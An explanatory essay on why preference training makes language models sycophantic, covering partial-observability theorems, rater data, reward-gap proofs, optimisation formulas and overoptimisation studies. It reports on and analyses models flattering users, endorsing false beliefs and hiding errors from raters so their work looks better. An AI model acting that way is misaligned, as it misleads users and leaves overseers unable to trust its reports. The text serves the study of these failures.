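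The CUDA example becomes a case of overjustification if the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the rater thinks that 90% of silent logs hide a failure. The best policy is then to stop after installing the drivers, which has a return of 1, but the log is silent, so the rater estimates its return at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors visible has a return of −2.5, which the rater estimates correctly. RLHF therefore selects the attempt, even though it usually fails, because the rater's estimate for it is higher.

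Their theorem states that at least one of these two failures occurs whenever RLHF selects the wrong policy. It assumes that the state fully determines the observation, that raters choose as described above, and that training finds the best policy for a reward learned from unlimited comparisons. It also assumes that the truly best policy does not tie for the highest J_obs.

The proof is short. For any sequence, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals G_obs − G. Averaging over everything a policy does gives

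Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ = J_obs − J,

where Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ are the average over- and underestimation errors. Compared with the truly best policy, the selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the right-hand side is larger. The left-hand side must be larger too, which requires a larger Ē⁺, a smaller Ē⁻ or both. Together with the higher J_obs, a larger Ē⁺ is deceptive inflation. Together with the lower J, a smaller Ē⁻ is overjustification.

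The theorem classifies failures but does not predict how common or how large they are. RLHF can still find the best policy under partial observability, as it does in the first CUDA example when the rater is suspicious enough. The word "deceptive" means only that the policy leads raters to overestimate it and looks better to them, and it implies no intention. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't calculate expected returns, but they consider the assumption that raters do so optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. J_obs and J would be equal for a perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the policy behaves, because she would know how often a silent log hides a failure, but they call that case unrealistic.

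The same mathematics applies to advice if the sequence of states continues after the rating. The conversation is then the observation, and the rater's belief is his forecast of what will follow. Suppose the user with the invented plan puts its chance of success at 70%, whichever answer he reads. He then values going ahead at 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 60 = 52 points. If he correctly predicts that he would go ahead with probability 80% after the endorsement and 30% after the warning, he values the endorsement at 0.8 × 52 = 41.6 points and the warning at 0.3 × 52 = 15.6. Their true values are −9.6 and −3.6. Relative to the warning, the endorsement is a case of deceptive inflation, and given his beliefs, it is reasonable for him to rate it higher.

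### Modelling what the rater believes

A developer who knew what raters believed when they made their choices could try to infer what they value. If a man who thinks the leak has stopped approves of the paint advice, his approval is evidence that he wants a dry, clean wall, not that he wants people to keep quiet about leaks.

Lang and colleagues simulated this with an artificial rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Besides the CUDA task, they used one in which the agent installs Python and can then install a package called NumPy. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message in the log, so the absence of a message may mean that the installation worked or that the agent never tried it. Ordinary RLHF selected a policy that never installed NumPy when the rater assumed that no message meant success, and one that printed a long log the rater did not want to see when the rater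 doubted it.

Across four settings of the two tasks, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the rater's choices did not contain enough information to identify the best policy.

In the CUDA task, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The rater's choices therefore depend only on the average reward for the two cases, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks them equally likely, her choices are consistent with the true rewards of 10 points for both, but also with 30 points for success with errors suppressed and −10 for success with errors visible. A system that inferred the second pair would suppress errors every time. More comparisons would not help, since both pairs predict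 the same choice in every comparison.

Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It is the set of changes to the return function that some assignment of rewards to states could produce and that would leave the rater's expected return the same for every possible observation. In the NumPy task, the only such change is zero, so the rater's choices determine the true return up to a constant. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the developer's model of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

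A developer would still have to find out what raters believe. People don't form a probability distribution over every state of a computer or every way a business might go, so Lang and Forré model beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a simulated robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early RLHF experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought the hand was holding it. A developer who knew about this mistake could treat their approval as evidence that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball. In this framework, the ambiguity disappears if the evaluators' beliefs about different observations are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to approximate human beliefs, but their work is theoretical.

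### Can a better forecaster solve the problem?

One objection is that a capable model can predict the outcome without seeing it. Models have trained on a lot of text about problems such as damp walls and failed businesses, so they may predict the results of a plan better than the user or a contractor can. The assistant would then have a much better idea of the outcome than the rater, who can't see it.

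A good forecast improves advice only if training rewards acting on it. A model that correctly puts the invented plan's chances at 30% still receives 4.5 for endorsing it and 3.6 for warning against it. Lang and colleagues' result covers even a perfectly informed system, since they assume that the policy has access to the full state and only the rater's view is restricted. Training can also improve a model's implicit predictions of what raters will like, which do raise its reward.

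The objection is right that forecasts and ratings are connected. A model with a good forecast can often explain it, and the explanation may change the rater's mind. For example, a warning that includes the failure rate of similar businesses might lower the user's estimate from 70% and earn a better rating than a bare warning. People can also be open to unexpected advice. Luettgau and colleagues found that participants were more likely to report following advice that had surprised them, although the researchers did not vary surprise experimentally. Developers can also reward good forecasts more directly, for example with hindsight feedback, in which people rate an answer after seeing a real or simulated consequence of acting on it.

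### Where results are visible at once

The problem shrinks when somebody can check the result before giving the reward. If a user asks for a function that sorts a list, a program can test the answer within seconds and test a second answer for comparison. The user's private circumstances rarely matter, and the test does not depend on a rater's skill. Formal proofs and arithmetic can be checked in a similar way, so developers can use verifiable rewards for them.

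In other tasks, the user's reaction is most of the outcome. Someone who wants a funny poem about a goldfish has largely got what they wanted if they laugh. There is little more to learn about the result later, and no expert could judge it better than the user.

Checks can still be incomplete. A unit test covers only the cases its author thought of, so a program can pass and then fail on an unusual input. The test result is a partial observation, like the log in the CUDA example, and a policy can do well on it without doing the job. Lang and Forré note that raters who check programs themselves may do no better, citing work in which models misled people who had too little time or competence to evaluate the models' code.

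Many conversations include some questions whose answers a program can check, such as how many litres of paint a wall of 12 square metres needs, and others whose answers it can't, such as whether to paint the wall this month.

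## How a preference for agreement enters the reward model

When no program can check an answer, a reward model learns only from raters' choices, so it can also learn any tendency they have to side with the user. Researchers have looked for this tendency in existing comparison data and in experiments with crowdworkers and advice seekers. They have usually found it, though it is often weak and sometimes harmless because the user was right.

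### What raters chose in existing data

Sharma and colleagues analysed the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic's crowdworkers had made for Bai and colleagues. They sampled 15,000 pairs of answers and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was friendlier and which agreed better with the user's beliefs. Each feature became a number φ, which was +1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted the formula

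P(first answer chosen) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of features in place of the difference in reward. The weight α for agreement estimates how much agreeing with the user adds to the log-odds of an answer being chosen when the two answers are otherwise equal. On held-out comparisons, the formula predicted 71.3% of choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

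Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the strongest predictors of which answer was chosen, but no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. An answer that differed from its rival only in agreeing with the user would therefore win at most about 56% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24. Truthfulness also helped an answer to win. When the researchers refitted the formula without some of the data or features, an authoritative tone sometimes predicted choices better than agreement did, but agreement remained among the strongest predictors.

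The control for truthfulness depends on the accuracy of GPT-4's labels. If users are usually right and GPT-4 missed some errors, the analysis will have attributed some of the effect of truthfulness to agreement. It also does not separate agreement with true beliefs from agreement with false ones.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about that distinction. The Meta researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made a claim. A language model rated how far each answer agreed with the user, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation, and judged whether the claim was valid. In a check of 299 answers, the model's verdicts matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

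The datasets were Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries chose among four answers.

| Compared with the rejected answer, the chosen one was | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin (more minus less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
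| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. These figures are close to Sharma and colleagues' estimate, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not hold other features constant.

Much of the preference was for agreement with valid claims. On valid factual claims, the margin was 14.5 points among Anthropic's crowdworkers, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. On invalid claims about morals or other people, it was lower among the crowdworkers (3.4) and in Community Alignment (−2.3), but higher in Chatbot Arena (23.4). Raising the stakes of the claim from low to high roughly doubled the margin in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 to 16.3 points, but cut it from 12.5 to 2.9 among the crowdworkers.

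Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement. That seems right for the three datasets as a whole, but the results are less reassuring for personal advice. Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement more strongly when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid than when a factual claim was valid.

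### Well-argued mistakes

Stored comparisons contain only the answers that models of the time happened to write. To test how raters handle a well-argued mistake, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They ranked the misconceptions by the probability that Anthropic's Claude 2 assigned to each. The easiest group included the belief that heat and temperature are the same, and one of the hardest groups included the belief that chameleons change colour to blend into any background.

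For each misconception, the researchers prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer that argued for the user's mistake. To make the sycophantic answer persuasive, they had a model write 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. The sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 arguments, while the correction contained no argument, so this figure may largely reflect higher scores for detail. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Those sycophantic answers were also selected to be as persuasive as possible, and ordinary ones would probably do worse.

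Five crowdworkers then judged each pair of a sycophantic answer and an explained correction, without internet access. They too tended to prefer the correction but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers infer that feedback from non-experts may not be enough to remove sycophancy. None of the crowdworkers had stated the misconception, so they had no pride to protect, and part of the problem is therefore the judgement gap described earlier.

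### Advice about quarrels

Unlike a misconception, a question about whether to apologise to one's sister usually has no correct answer that somebody can look up. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied questions like this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts and, among answers that explicitly took a side, measured the share that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

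According to the *Science* article, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The 49 is best read as percentage points. On 3,027 requests for general advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the article reports the models' rates as differences from that figure, averaging 48 percentage points higher. The models therefore endorsed the action about 87% of the time, whereas a relative increase of 48% would have meant only 58%.

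The second set of prompts confirms this reading. It consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and in every case the community had said yes. The human endorsement rate was therefore 0%, and the models' average was 51%. A relative increase over zero is undefined, so the 51 must be in percentage points. On the third set, statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature, the models endorsed the user 47% of the time. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 48.7, which is presumably the source of the 49.

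The human rate of zero for the Reddit posts results from how the researchers chose them and does not mean that people never side with a wrongdoer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that endorsing a plan in reply to a general request for advice may be sensible. The Reddit result is stronger evidence of sycophancy, because the models sided with about half of the writers whom other people had judged to be in the wrong.

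The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum in which readers had blamed the writer, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their conduct. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real quarrel of their own with a model that either affirmed or criticised their conduct. The table gives the estimated effect of affirmation compared with criticism, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

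| | Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's tone | Imagined quarrel, varying the supposed author | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Intention to return for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

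Participants rated affirming replies higher in every experiment, but were less willing to make peace after reading them. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation. This may be partly because affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Some participants described the affirming models as "objective" or "fair".

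These experiments come closer to measuring outcome quality than a set of comparisons can, because they record what users intend to do next. They don't record whether users actually reconciled with anyone. In the live chats, the model had only the participant's account, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people often read neutral replies as approval. The higher ratings may therefore reflect dislike of criticism as much as a liking for agreement. A reward model trained on comparisons between the two kinds of reply would learn the same preference either way.

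### From choices to a reward gap

The learned reward favours sycophancy when the reward gap is positive. This gap is the mean learned reward of answers that agree with a user's false belief minus the mean for answers that correct it. Shapira and colleagues worked out which features of raters' choices make the gap positive.

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting answer, which Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs, can create the gap. Suppose the man with the damp wall wrongly believes that the leak has stopped, and raters compare two answers that accept his belief but recommend different paints. Their choice shows which of the two should score higher, but not how agreeing answers should score relative to correcting ones. Adding 5 points to every agreeing answer would not change the reward model's predictions about such pairs. The same is true for pairs in which both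 answers tell him to look for the leak.

For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. The mixed-pair bias statistic, B, is the average log-odds of that preference:

B = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs,

where each answer counts in proportion to how often the policy gives it before RLHF. Theorem 4 states that the reward gap is positive exactly when B is positive. It assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to assign any scores, and raters whose choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula.

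Under these assumptions, training makes the reward model predict every P correctly, so for each mixed pair the agreeing answer's reward minus the correcting answer's reward equals log(P / (1 − P)). Averaging both sides over all mixed pairs gives the reward gap on the left and B on the right, so the two are equal and have the same sign.

It might seem that the gap must be positive if raters side with the agreeing answer in most mixed pairs, but this isn't so. Suppose the policy has ten equally common agreeing answers for the man with the damp wall, and one correction. Nine of the ten recommend a decent stain-blocking paint, and each beats the correction 55% of the time. The tenth tells him to seal wet plaster under gloss paint, and it wins only 5% of the time. The log-odds are 0.20 for each of the nine and −2.94 for the tenth, so the average is

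(9 × 0.20 − 2.94) / 10 ≈ −0.11.

The reward gap is negative, although the agreeing answer is the favourite in nine pairs out of ten. Agreement can even win most of the votes and still have the lower mean reward. If the nine answers won 60% of the time and the tenth 1%, agreement would take 54% of all votes, but B would be −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that the share of votes can be as close to 100% as one likes while the gap stays negative, provided that the rare losses are heavy enough. (The mean gap determines the direction of training only under weak optimisation pressure. Nine of the ten agreeing answers still outscore the correction, and a strong optimiser can find them.)

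This makes the stored comparisons harder to interpret. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' margins count wins and losses, whereas B depends on how lopsided each pair is, which is hard to estimate from a single vote. When every P is fairly close to 50%, log-odds are nearly proportional to the distance from 50%, so the two measures will usually agree. They can disagree when a few of the answers that agree with the user are so bad that almost nobody chooses them.

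Real choices won't fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. For example, the formula requires the log-odds of answer a beating c, plus those of c beating d, to equal those of a beating d. Raters can violate this requirement if they judge different pairs by different standards. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four answers in which the requirement fails, and B is 0.32 but the reward gap is −0.07.

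Theorem 5 limits how far such a mismatch can mislead. Let ε be the average error in the reward model's predicted win probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

If the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, the last term is 0.02 / 0.09 = 0.22, so any B above 0.22 guarantees a positive gap. A B of 0.22 is a mild preference, with the agreeing answer winning about 55.5% of the time. With an average error of 10 points, the threshold rises to 1.11, or a 75% win rate, so the guarantee is useful only if the reward model predicts raters well.

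B measures a bias towards whatever the user thinks, not towards one side of a question. The man's neighbour might have an identical stain and be wrongly convinced that her pipes are leaking. If raters favoured agreement in both conversations, a reward model could learn to reward agreement even from data that covered both sides equally.

### Where the preference might come from

Shapira and colleagues suggest courtesy as one of two reasons why raters might favour a wrong answer that agrees with the user. A rater may know that the user is mistaken and still choose the answer that spares the user's feelings. Tone alone doesn't seem to explain this preference, because Sharma and colleagues found an effect of agreement after controlling for politeness, friendliness and empathy. Participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues also responded to whether a reply took their side, but whether it was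 warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like had no significant effect on how highly they rated its quality.

The rater may also share the user's mistake. A rater who believes that chameleons match any background will mark down an answer that correctly says they don't. This fits the finding that crowdworkers were less reliable on harder misconceptions, if the misconceptions that Claude 2 rated as plausible are also the ones that many people believe. But the crowdworkers may have had no view on these subjects until they read a persuasive answer.

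Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a reward model may also learn to favour agreement when the raters do nothing wrong. If most claims in a dataset are valid, raters will mostly reward agreement for good reasons, and the model may learn that agreement is good in general. Suppose that users are right in 80% of conversations, where raters prefer the agreeing answer 70% of the time, and wrong in the other 20%, where raters prefer it only 40% of the time. A reward model that cannot distinguish true claims from false ones has to give agreement the same bonus in every conversation. Since raters prefer the agreeing answer 64% of the time overall, the best-fitting bonus is log(0.64 / 0.36), or about 0.58. Matching the raters' choices on the false claims would require a penalty of about 0.41.

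This is a prediction gap, because the raters preferred correction whenever the user was wrong. The gap cannot occur under Theorem 4, which assumes a perfectly flexible reward model and unlimited data. Unlike courtesy or shared error, the gap should shrink if developers collect more comparisons on false claims or train a reward model with more factual knowledge.

If the bias comes largely from raters sharing the prompt writer's mistakes, it should be worst when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. Someone who writes that a leak has stopped presumably believes it, whereas an independent rater might not. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that RLHF produces more sycophantic reward models and policies when people rate answers to their own prompts than when others rate them.

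The existing datasets offer only a hint that people favour agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions. Chatbot Arena voters do this, and on invalid moral and interpersonal claims their margin in favour of agreement was 20 points larger than that of Anthropic's crowdworkers. But the crowdworkers also wrote their own prompts, although they were paid participants and may not have meant what they wrote. On contested factual claims, the crowdworkers' margin was slightly larger, at 9.8 points against 7.8. The datasets also differ in their topics, models and instructions. A proper test would have the people who wrote the prompts and strangers rate the same answers. The result would matter for training on thumbs-up ratings, which always come from the person who asked.

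### How public reward models score agreement

Whatever its cause, a bias towards agreement should show up in a reward model's scores. Shapira and colleagues looked for it using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer, for instance by asking whether muscle can turn into fat and adding "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges an answer the assistant has already given.

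For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to be accurate and correct the user. They scored all 128 with three publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons, which had about 0.4 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They then subtracted the mean score of the correcting answers from the mean score of the agreeing ones.

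The gap was positive on roughly 30–40% of prompts, slightly more often when users challenged the assistant than when they suggested an answer. The share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better in this respect.

The measurement has some weaknesses. An instruction to support the user may produce more encouraging or less hedged answers, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment, so part of the gap may reflect a preference for style. At least one prompt asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, so it does not test agreement with a false belief. Companies often use much larger reward models, which may encode more facts. Nobody collected human choices between these answers, so the experiment does not show whether the gap follows raters' log-odds, as Theorem 4 predicts, or whether the reward models mispredicted their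 raters' choices.

On the remaining 60–70% of prompts, answers that told the user he was wrong had the higher mean score. A reward model with no leaning either way would have shown a positive gap on about half the prompts, so these three leaned towards correction more often than not. Best-of-N selection therefore made answers less sycophantic on the prompts with a negative gap and more sycophantic on those with a positive one.

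Agreement can receive a higher average reward even when correction scores higher on most prompts. If agreement scored 1 point higher than correction on 35 prompts in 100 and 0.2 points lower on the other 65, it would still score 0.22 points higher on average.

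## How optimisation amplifies agreement

A reward gap changes what users read only when a developer optimises a policy against the reward model. The size of the change depends on the gap, the optimisation pressure, and how often the policy agreed with users before optimisation. Shapira and colleagues derived formulas for this effect from the exact solution of the RLHF objective.

### From a reward gap to a change in behaviour

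Written as a formula, the exact solution for an original policy π₀ is

π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z.

Z is the average of e^(β·r) over π₀'s answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. An answer becomes more common if its e^(β·r) is above this average and rarer if it is below.

Suppose the man with the damp wall wrongly believes that the leak has stopped. The original policy agrees with him 30% of the time and corrects him 70% of the time. For simplicity, assume every agreeing answer has a learned reward of 0.5 and every correcting answer a reward of 0. At β = 1, optimisation multiplies the weight of the agreeing answers by e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, from 0.30 to 0.49, and leaves the weight of the corrections at 0.70. So 0.49 / 1.19, or 41%, of the new policy's answers agree with him. Optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × gap), where the gap is the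 difference in reward between agreeing and correcting answers.

| Agreement at the start | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.5 | 41% | 76% | 98% |
| 30% | −0.5 | 21% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 1% | +0.5 | 1.6% | 7% | 60% |

When the gap is negative, the same procedure makes the policy less sycophantic. Optimisation therefore strengthens whichever behaviour the reward model scores higher, and has no bias towards agreement of its own.

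A policy that starts at 1% agreement almost always corrects the man. Training at β = 4 multiplies its odds of agreeing by 7.4, as it does for the policy that starts at 30%, but its agreement rises by only 6 percentage points instead of 46. A model that is very likely to give the correct answer, whatever the user thinks, is therefore less affected. At β = 10, though, the policy that starts at 1% would still agree in 60% of its answers.

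### The general formulas

Real rewards vary from answer to answer. Let g be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Write E₀ and Cov₀ for averages and covariances over the original policy's answers, and E_β for averages over the optimised policy's answers. Theorem 1 states that

E_β[g] − E₀[g] = Cov₀(g, e^(β·r)) / Z.

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Optimisation therefore increases sycophancy on a prompt exactly when the factor e^(β·r) is larger on average for the original policy's sycophantic answers than for its other answers.

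The proof is short. From the formula for the optimal policy, E_β[g] = E₀[g · e^(β·r)] / Z. Since Z = E₀[e^(β·r)], subtracting E₀[g] gives

(E₀[g · e^(β·r)] − E₀[g] · E₀[e^(β·r)]) / Z,

and the numerator is the definition of the covariance.

Because g is either 0 or 1, the formula has a simpler form. Let p be the share of the original policy's answers that agree, let m₁ be the average of e^(β·r) over those answers, and let m₀ be the average over the corrections. Then

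change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

For the man with the damp wall at β = 1, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.65 / 1.19, or about 11 percentage points. Optimisation shifts a more certain model less because the factor p(1 − p) is smaller. It is 0.21 for a policy that agrees 30% of the time and 0.01 for one that agrees 1% of the time.

When optimisation pressure is weak (β is small), e^(β·r) is close to 1 + β·r, so agreement changes by roughly β · p(1 − p) · (reward gap). Whether it rises or falls then depends only on the sign of the reward gap. In the example, this approximation gives a change of 10.5 points at β = 1, compared with an exact value of 11.4.

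Theorem 2 extends the small-β result to a whole set of prompts. If the covariance between agreement and reward is positive on average, then there is some β₀ > 0 such that any pressure up to β₀ increases sycophancy overall. The theorem does not specify how large β₀ is.

In the earlier example, the gap was +1 on 35 prompts in 100 and −0.2 on the other 65. If the original policy agrees 30% of the time on every prompt, then at β = 1 agreement rises to 54% on the 35 prompts and falls to 26% on the rest. The overall rate rises from 30% to 36%.

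Theorem 3 gives the corresponding result for best-of-N. Let U(y) be the share of the original policy's answers whose reward is no higher than that of y. Then

E_N[g] − E₀[g] = N · Cov₀(g, U^(N−1)),

where E_N is the average over the answers that best-of-N selects. An answer wins if none of the other N − 1 draws beats it, which has probability U^(N−1), and any of the N draws can be the winner. Sycophancy therefore increases when sycophantic answers are over-represented near the top of the reward ranking.

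In the example with a positive gap, best-of-N returns an agreeing answer whenever it draws at least one. The probability is 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% for four draws and over 99% for sixteen. If the gap is negative, best-of-four returns an agreeing answer only if all four draws agree, which happens 0.8% of the time. Best-of-N depends only on how the answers rank, so a gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 5. In KL-regularised training, a gap of 0.01 would barely change the policy at β = 4.

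### How strong pressure can reverse the direction

When β is large, e^(β·r) grows so steeply with r that a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1. Of the agreeing answers, 99% have a reward of 0 and 1% have a reward of 5, perhaps because they defend the man's belief unusually well. The agreeing answers then average 0.05, so the reward gap is 0.05 − 1 = −0.95, which strongly favours correction.

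Weak optimisation pressure reduces agreement from 30% to 22% at β = 0.5, but agreement rises to 28% at β = 1 and 93% at β = 2. By then, nearly all the policy's answers are ones that made up only 0.3% of the original policy's output. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which the average reward favours agreement but a few excellent corrections eventually dominate as the pressure increases.

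Best-of-N can select an exceptional answer only if one is among the N answers it samples. With these rewards, it would select an answer that agrees 2% of the time when N is 4, 5% when N is 16 and 95% when N is 1,000.

Exceptionally bad answers can also make the average misleading. In the earlier example with ten paint recommendations, the reward gap is negative, but training increases agreement once β exceeds about a third. Above that value, the nine decent recommendations gain more probability than the terrible one loses.

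### Testing the predicted direction

Shapira and colleagues tested these predictions on the factual questions for which they had measured reward gaps. They applied best-of-N to a Llama 3 model trained with supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative one.

The same reward model had sorted the prompts and selected the answers, so some match between the two was unsurprising. However, the researchers had measured the gaps on answers that other models wrote when told to agree or to correct. The test shows that those gaps also predict what happens to a different model's ordinary answers.

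The researchers also compared the fine-tuned model with a version further trained with PPO. The PPO version was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. Their account predicts a difference in this direction, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

The formulas for training describe the exact optimum for a fixed reward model, which real training only approximates. All prompts share the same network weights, so training on one prompt can change the answers to another. A policy that learns to agree with users who are right might then agree more with users who are wrong. The link to raters' preferences also assumes unlimited comparisons. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect reward models could alter the predicted effects. Theorem 3 needs fewer assumptions, because best-of-N does not train the policy and the formula describes its selection exactly, apart from ties.

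### Overoptimisation

Optimising against an imperfect reward model can also make answers worse by the raters' own standards. This is called overoptimisation. The learned reward keeps rising while the true reward peaks and then falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the classic experiments for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring true human preferences throughout training would have required very many labels, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimised against the proxies using reinforcement learning or best-of-N, and checked the results with the gold model.

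The gold reward first rose and then declined as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for reinforcement learning was close to

gold reward = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b depend on the size of the proxy reward model and the amount of data behind it. If a = 2 and b = 1, for example, the gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and is back at its starting level at about 55.

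The problem also occurs in training without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), studied methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), using GPT-4's judgements to measure true quality. The same formula fitted their results well. Correcting for answer length did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The effect of the amount of preference data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied this amount but did not find an explicit law.

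In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model represents raters' preferences, not users' outcomes. Overoptimisation in this sense exploits the prediction gap, because the policy finds answers that the reward model scores higher than people would. Sycophancy can also grow when the reward model predicts raters' preferences perfectly.

Suppose that 62% of raters really prefer answers that go along with the man's belief about the leak. A reward gap of 0.5 then accurately predicts their choices. Training at β = 4 increases agreement from 30% to 76%. If raters compared the new policy's answers with the original policy's, they would prefer the new ones about 56% of the time. A developer who checked for overoptimisation by collecting fresh ratings would therefore see an improvement.

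The two problems therefore need different remedies. New human comparisons of the policy's answers can correct errors in the reward model, but not a bias that it has accurately learned from people. Reducing optimisation pressure limits the damage in both cases, but loses some of the improvements that raters were right to reward.

### Was the sycophancy there before RLHF?

The amplification formulas take p, the original policy's rate of agreement, as given. A rival explanation is that most of a model's sycophancy comes from pretraining text or fine-tuning data, so it is already reflected in p, and preference training adds little.

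Early studies disagreed about whether models are sycophantic before RLHF. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's larger PaLM base models, and found that it increased with model size and again with instruction tuning. But an author writing as nostalgebraist ran one of Perez and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

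Researchers can now examine the question stage by stage, because some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three such models at each main stage of training. One test measured how often a model dropped a correct answer to a maths or medical question when the user argued against it. Another measured how often the model sided with the user's opinions, where 50% would be neutral. The third counted emotional validation, indirect guidance and acceptance of the user's framing in personal advice.

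| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Siding with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
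| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Before preference training, the fine-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high as they or their successors did afterwards. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, during the training on verifiable rewards that followed preference training. The advice test covers more than sycophancy as defined here, because an assistant can validate a user's feelings without endorsing a false belief.

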